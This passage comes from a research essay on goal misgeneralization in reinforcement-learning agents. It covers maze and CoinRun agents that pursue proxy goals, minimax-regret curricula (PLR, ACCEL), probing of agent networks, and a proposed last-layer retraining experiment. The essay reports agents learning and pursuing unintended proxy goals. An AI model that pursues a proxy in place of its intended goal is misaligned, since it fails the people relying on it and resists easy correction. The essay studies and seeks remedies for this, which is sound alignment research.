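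More variety can also worsen performance. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task different ones, another policy's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. Other researchers try to change what the policy learns from the same data. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) identifies which parts of the input cause the expert's actions, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains an internal representation that depends less on visual appearance.

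### Do goals add anything to the idea of a shortcut?

If policies trained on labels fail in the same way, goal misgeneralization may just be shortcut learning in systems that act. Shah and colleagues' definition partly supports this view, because it applies to any learning system capable of the intended goal and does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

One of their examples is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The model had received no rewards and no further training for this task. They also count image classifiers that detect rulers instead of tumours, or snow instead of wolves, as examples. On this view, Waterbirds is a case of goal misgeneralization in which the network's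 goal is to identify the background.

The objection is that "goal" then just means whatever a model computes. Langosco and colleagues argue that skills and goals are hard to separate in a classifier but not in an agent. An agent's skills are roughly its knowledge of how the environment works, and its goal is roughly what it treats as rewarding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction between a shortcut policy, a habit of acting in certain ways, and a shortcut reward function, which the agent can pursue in new ways when circumstances change.

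If something blocks the usual route, an agent with a habit should fail, while an agent with a proxy goal should find another way to its goal. The maze agents that Suau and colleagues pushed onto the wrong path behaved as if they had a habit. The CoinRun agent got past enemies and obstacles in new levels to reach the end, which fits a proxy goal better. However, its actor and critic pointed to different goals, and "keep moving right while avoiding danger" would describe its behaviour just as well.

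The distinction matters more for the harm an agent can do than for the share of counterexamples it needs. A network that labels a waterbird as a landbird because the background is a forest makes one error at a time, whereas the agent with the misleading partner used its skills in a way that repeatedly incurred penalties. But none of the experiments on the share of distinguishing levels tested whether agents with a proxy goal are harder to correct than agents with a habit.

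## Do reweighting and last-layer retraining have counterparts for agents?

Designers who can recognize distinguishing levels can generate them more often, which does for an agent what group reweighting does for a classifier. Usually they can't recognize these levels, because they don't know which proxy the agent will learn. Minimax regret addresses this with a program, called the adversary, that picks training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. The method works well in small games if the adversary can find such levels and estimate the shortfall. Last-layer retraining seems not to have been tried on an agent that pursues a proxy goal.

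### From the worst group to the worst levels

Group DRO looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the highest average loss of any group,

min over θ of max over *g* of *L*_g(θ).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for the policy π that minimizes the highest average regret over any distribution of levels Λ,

min over π of max over Λ of regret(π, Λ).

Both objectives put the weight wherever the model does worst. But group DRO can only shift weight among groups labelled in advance, while the adversary can choose any level available to it and needs no labels for the proxy. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where it could have reached cheese somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

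An adversary that looked for low return instead would find unsolvable levels. Suppose the mouse always runs to the corner and stays there, and the discount factor is 0.999 per step.

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walls cut off the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, 51 steps away | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 11 steps away | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

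The mouse gets the same return on the unsolvable level and the distinguishing level, but it can learn only from the second. Group DRO has a similar weakness, since a group with many wrong labels would keep a high loss whatever the network learned.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested adversaries that minimize return in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In the cheese game, for most training distributions, about 80% of the levels these adversaries collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels, probably because they rarely received a reward.

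### What the theorem guarantees

With ordinary training, a policy that pursues the proxy can be nearly optimal if distinguishing levels are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can't happen with minimax regret (Theorem 2). If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return after training is within ε of the best possible, whatever the share of distinguishing levels during or after training.

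The proof takes three steps:

1. The policy observes the whole level, so a single policy can behave optimally in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels.
3. The levels the agent meets after training are one such distribution, so its return there falls short by at most ε.

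In the earlier example, a policy that earned nothing in distinguishing levels lost only 0.02 on average when these made up 2% of training. Its worst-case regret is 1, so it would not be nearly optimal under the new objective. The converse of the theorem also holds, so any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every distribution of levels is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

The guarantee weakens if the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, because the shortfall can then grow to ε + η. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. If two levels look identical but require different actions, every policy has regret in at least one of them. Once the agent has reduced its regret elsewhere to this unavoidable amount, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective.

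The theorem describes a solution but doesn't show that training will find it. Getting within 0.02 of the best return in the worst levels is also much harder than doing so on average.

### How the adversary finds levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods, dating from 2021 and 2022, that approximate this objective. The simpler one, prioritized level replay (PLR), maintains a collection of 4,096 levels:

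1. Generate 256 levels from the usual training distribution. Let the agent play them without learning from them, and estimate its regret in each.
2. Add levels to the collection if their estimated regret is high enough, replacing those with the lowest.
3. In about a third of the cycles, draw levels from the collection instead, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update the estimates.

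ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", trains on the collection in about half of the cycles and adds another step:

4. After each round of training, make 12 random changes to each level the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Estimate the regret in the edited levels and keep the highest.

PLR resembles Just Train Twice, which uses a classifier's errors to find counterexamples. But PLR updates its selection throughout training, and it uses regret to distinguish levels where the agent could do better from impossible ones.

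The adversary calculates regret using one of two estimates of the best possible return. The exact version solves each level with an algorithm. In the cheese games, the algorithm finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level, and subtracts the agent's current average return to get the regret.

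### Results in the three games

In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with either method and either estimate generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while agents trained on a fixed distribution needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did best, preventing goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

At that share, ACCEL would have generated only about 16 distinguishing levels in a 200-million-step run. With fixed sampling, a mouse that trained on about 15,600 such levels still preferred the corner. ACCEL's edits changed the walls and the starting point but never moved the cheese, so every cheese position outside the corner came from those few generated levels. Here, giving a few distinguishing levels much more weight and adding variety through edits worked better than supplying a thousand times as many at their natural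 frequency. In the Colored MNIST experiments, by contrast, new counterexamples helped more than extra weight did.

The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run because the agent also had to play levels it did not train on. But the extra computation alone doesn't explain their success. In Cheese on a Dish at very small shares, fixed sampling with 1.5 billion training steps did worse than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million.

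The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than fixed sampling and the adversary did not choose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred naturally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the regret estimate. Distinguishing levels in this game have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, and without one the estimate doesn't reflect that a much better return was possible. They think ACCEL's edits then made the adversary's choice of levels even worse.

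The practical estimate of regret can miss the levels that matter most. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in some level, its best return and its current return are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero too. The adversary can't use the estimate to find such a level until the agent has succeeded there at least once. The same need for an initial success makes rewards a weak training signal.

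Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), exact regret can't be computed in complex environments because that requires knowing the optimal policy. That paper instead favours levels with high "learnability", which the agent solves some of the time. This measure could have the same problem, since a level where the agent always follows the proxy and always fails has no learnability either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

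### What the adversary needs

An adversary can only select levels that it encounters, so neither PLR nor the main version of ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere did prevent it, with both estimates of regret.

This success is less surprising given that moving the cheese at random usually produces a distinguishing level, so the researchers had in effect put such levels back into training. They had to let the adversary move the cheese, though they did not have to specify the proxy. In another version, the last edit usually returned the cheese to the corner, to match the training distribution, where the cheese is rarely anywhere else. That version did worse than the one that left the cheese where it was.

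The reward also has to be correct in the levels the adversary selects. Suppose a faulty reward function rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in a few unusual levels where the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes to the cheese would then have high measured regret, and the adversary would choose those levels repeatedly. Under fixed sampling, they would stay rare. Qiao and colleagues' method for classifiers gave mislabeled examples almost no weight, but it had a trusted set of labeled examples to compare them with.

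### Does the agent already know where the cheese is?

Last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds because, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, the network has features for the bird as well as the background. The same remedy could work for an agent only if its network represents the intended goal while the agent pursues the proxy.

One maze agent clearly responds to the cheese itself, even though Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the agent reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy which way it would go. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the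 cheese was close by.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent toward a chosen part of the maze.

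Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. They could strengthen the pull of the corner but not reduce it. A remedy would have to strengthen the pull of the cheese, which is the intended goal, and weaken the pull of the corner. Both of these failed here, although retraining could change the network in ways that adding a fixed pattern cannot.

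This agent is also an easy case, because the cheese was usually a few squares away from the exact corner in training, which gave the agent some incentive to learn where the cheese was. The CoinRun agent had no such incentive, and the evidence that it represents the coin is weaker. A visible coin hardly changed its critic's predictions. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected those predictions, and the wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin.

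An agent may also represent something other than what its designers have in mind. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes to find out why an agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Many agents seem to have detected the line mainly through one of these two channels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. Those that chose the line may have been following the green channel, even though they appeared to have learned the line's shape. If the shape is missing from an agent's features, retraining the last layer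 can't make the agent follow it.

### Is the last layer the right place?

Retraining the last layer may not redirect an agent to the cheese, even if earlier layers represent where the cheese is. The last layer of a policy has to choose the next step, rather than name a bird as a classifier's does, and the right step depends on the route. If the cheese is at the lower left, the mouse may still have to go up at the next junction. Earlier layers have to compute the route, and in an agent that pursues the corner they may compute only the route to the corner.

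Measurements on an agent that plays Heist, a game in which it collects keys in a fixed order and then a gem, suggest that this could be a problem. The post *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* reports how accurately probes, which are simple linear classifiers, could predict two things from each layer.

| Layer | Current target | Direction to move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Third convolutional layer | 99.3% | 63.6% |
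| Fourth convolutional layer | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected layer | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected layer | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Final layer | 20.4% (chance) | 21.1% (chance) |

A new final layer could use only the output of the layer before it, which has already lost some information about the target. The agent normally went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in an earlier layer, the fourth convolutional layer, made it go to the green key first in up to 94% of cases, and it could still find its way through the maze. This agent had learned its intended task, so the results don't show what a misgeneralizing agent would represent, but they suggest that an earlier layer may be better to retrain.

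### Brief retraining of a whole agent

Armstrong and colleagues retrained a CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins for 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million for a standard agent. The agent received no true rewards in these levels. Instead, an algorithm from the researchers' company proposed two possible reward functions, a person chose the right one, and the agent trained on it. The agent then collected 71.7% of moved coins. This is 36% on the scale where the simple program that mostly moves right scores 0% and a perfect agent scores 100%. The standard agent scored 8%.

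This suggests that brief retraining can correct part of the error, but it doesn't show whether the agent already represented the coin. The algorithm is proprietary, and the researchers did not compare the effects of retraining different layers.

An old goal can also survive retraining. Brown and Young trained 96 agents for 3 million steps to reach one object, then for another 3 million to reach a different one. After the second phase, the agents still valued features of the first object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents also ended up valuing the new object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. A mouse that already values the corner might likewise learn little about the cheese from levels where the cheese is in the corner.

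However, the first object was absent during the second stage of these experiments, so nothing taught the agents to stop pursuing it. In levels with the cheese elsewhere, the corner is still present, and going there earns no reward. Training on those levels should weaken the old goal faster, but these experiments didn't test this.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have retrained only the last layer of a policy that pursues a proxy goal, either in a game or in a language-model agent. The maze would be a good place to start. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of 15 maze agents, including one whose cheese was always in the exact corner, so it had no distinguishing levels at all. Researchers could do the following:

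1. Train at least ten agents with different random seeds at each of several shares of distinguishing levels, such as 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.
2. Generate new mazes with the cheese in random places, and calculate the shortest path to it from every square.
3. Keep each network's features fixed and fit a new last layer that predicts the first step of that path. Using labels avoids the weak signal from rewards.
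4. Let the retrained agent play, add the situations it gets into to the data, and fit the layer again. Its mistakes may take it to places that the first set of examples did not cover.
5. Test it in unseen mazes, recording how often it reaches the cheese and how often it goes to the corner instead.

Interpreting the results would require fitting the same layer to two other networks, one untrained and one trained to reach the corner in mazes without cheese. These comparisons would show how much of the success came from features unrelated to the intended goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar control, comparing probes of an agent's internal activity with probes of the raw image. Retraining earlier layers, and then the whole network, on the same mazes would also be needed to show where the necessary information is missing.

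If retraining the last layer were enough to make the agent go to the cheese, the earlier layers would already compute a route there and the last layer would give it too little weight, as ordinary networks do with bird features in Waterbirds. If the agent improved only when earlier layers were retrained, it might represent the cheese's location without computing a route to it. If it improved only when the whole network was retrained, and no faster than an untrained network, it would probably have learned little about the cheese.
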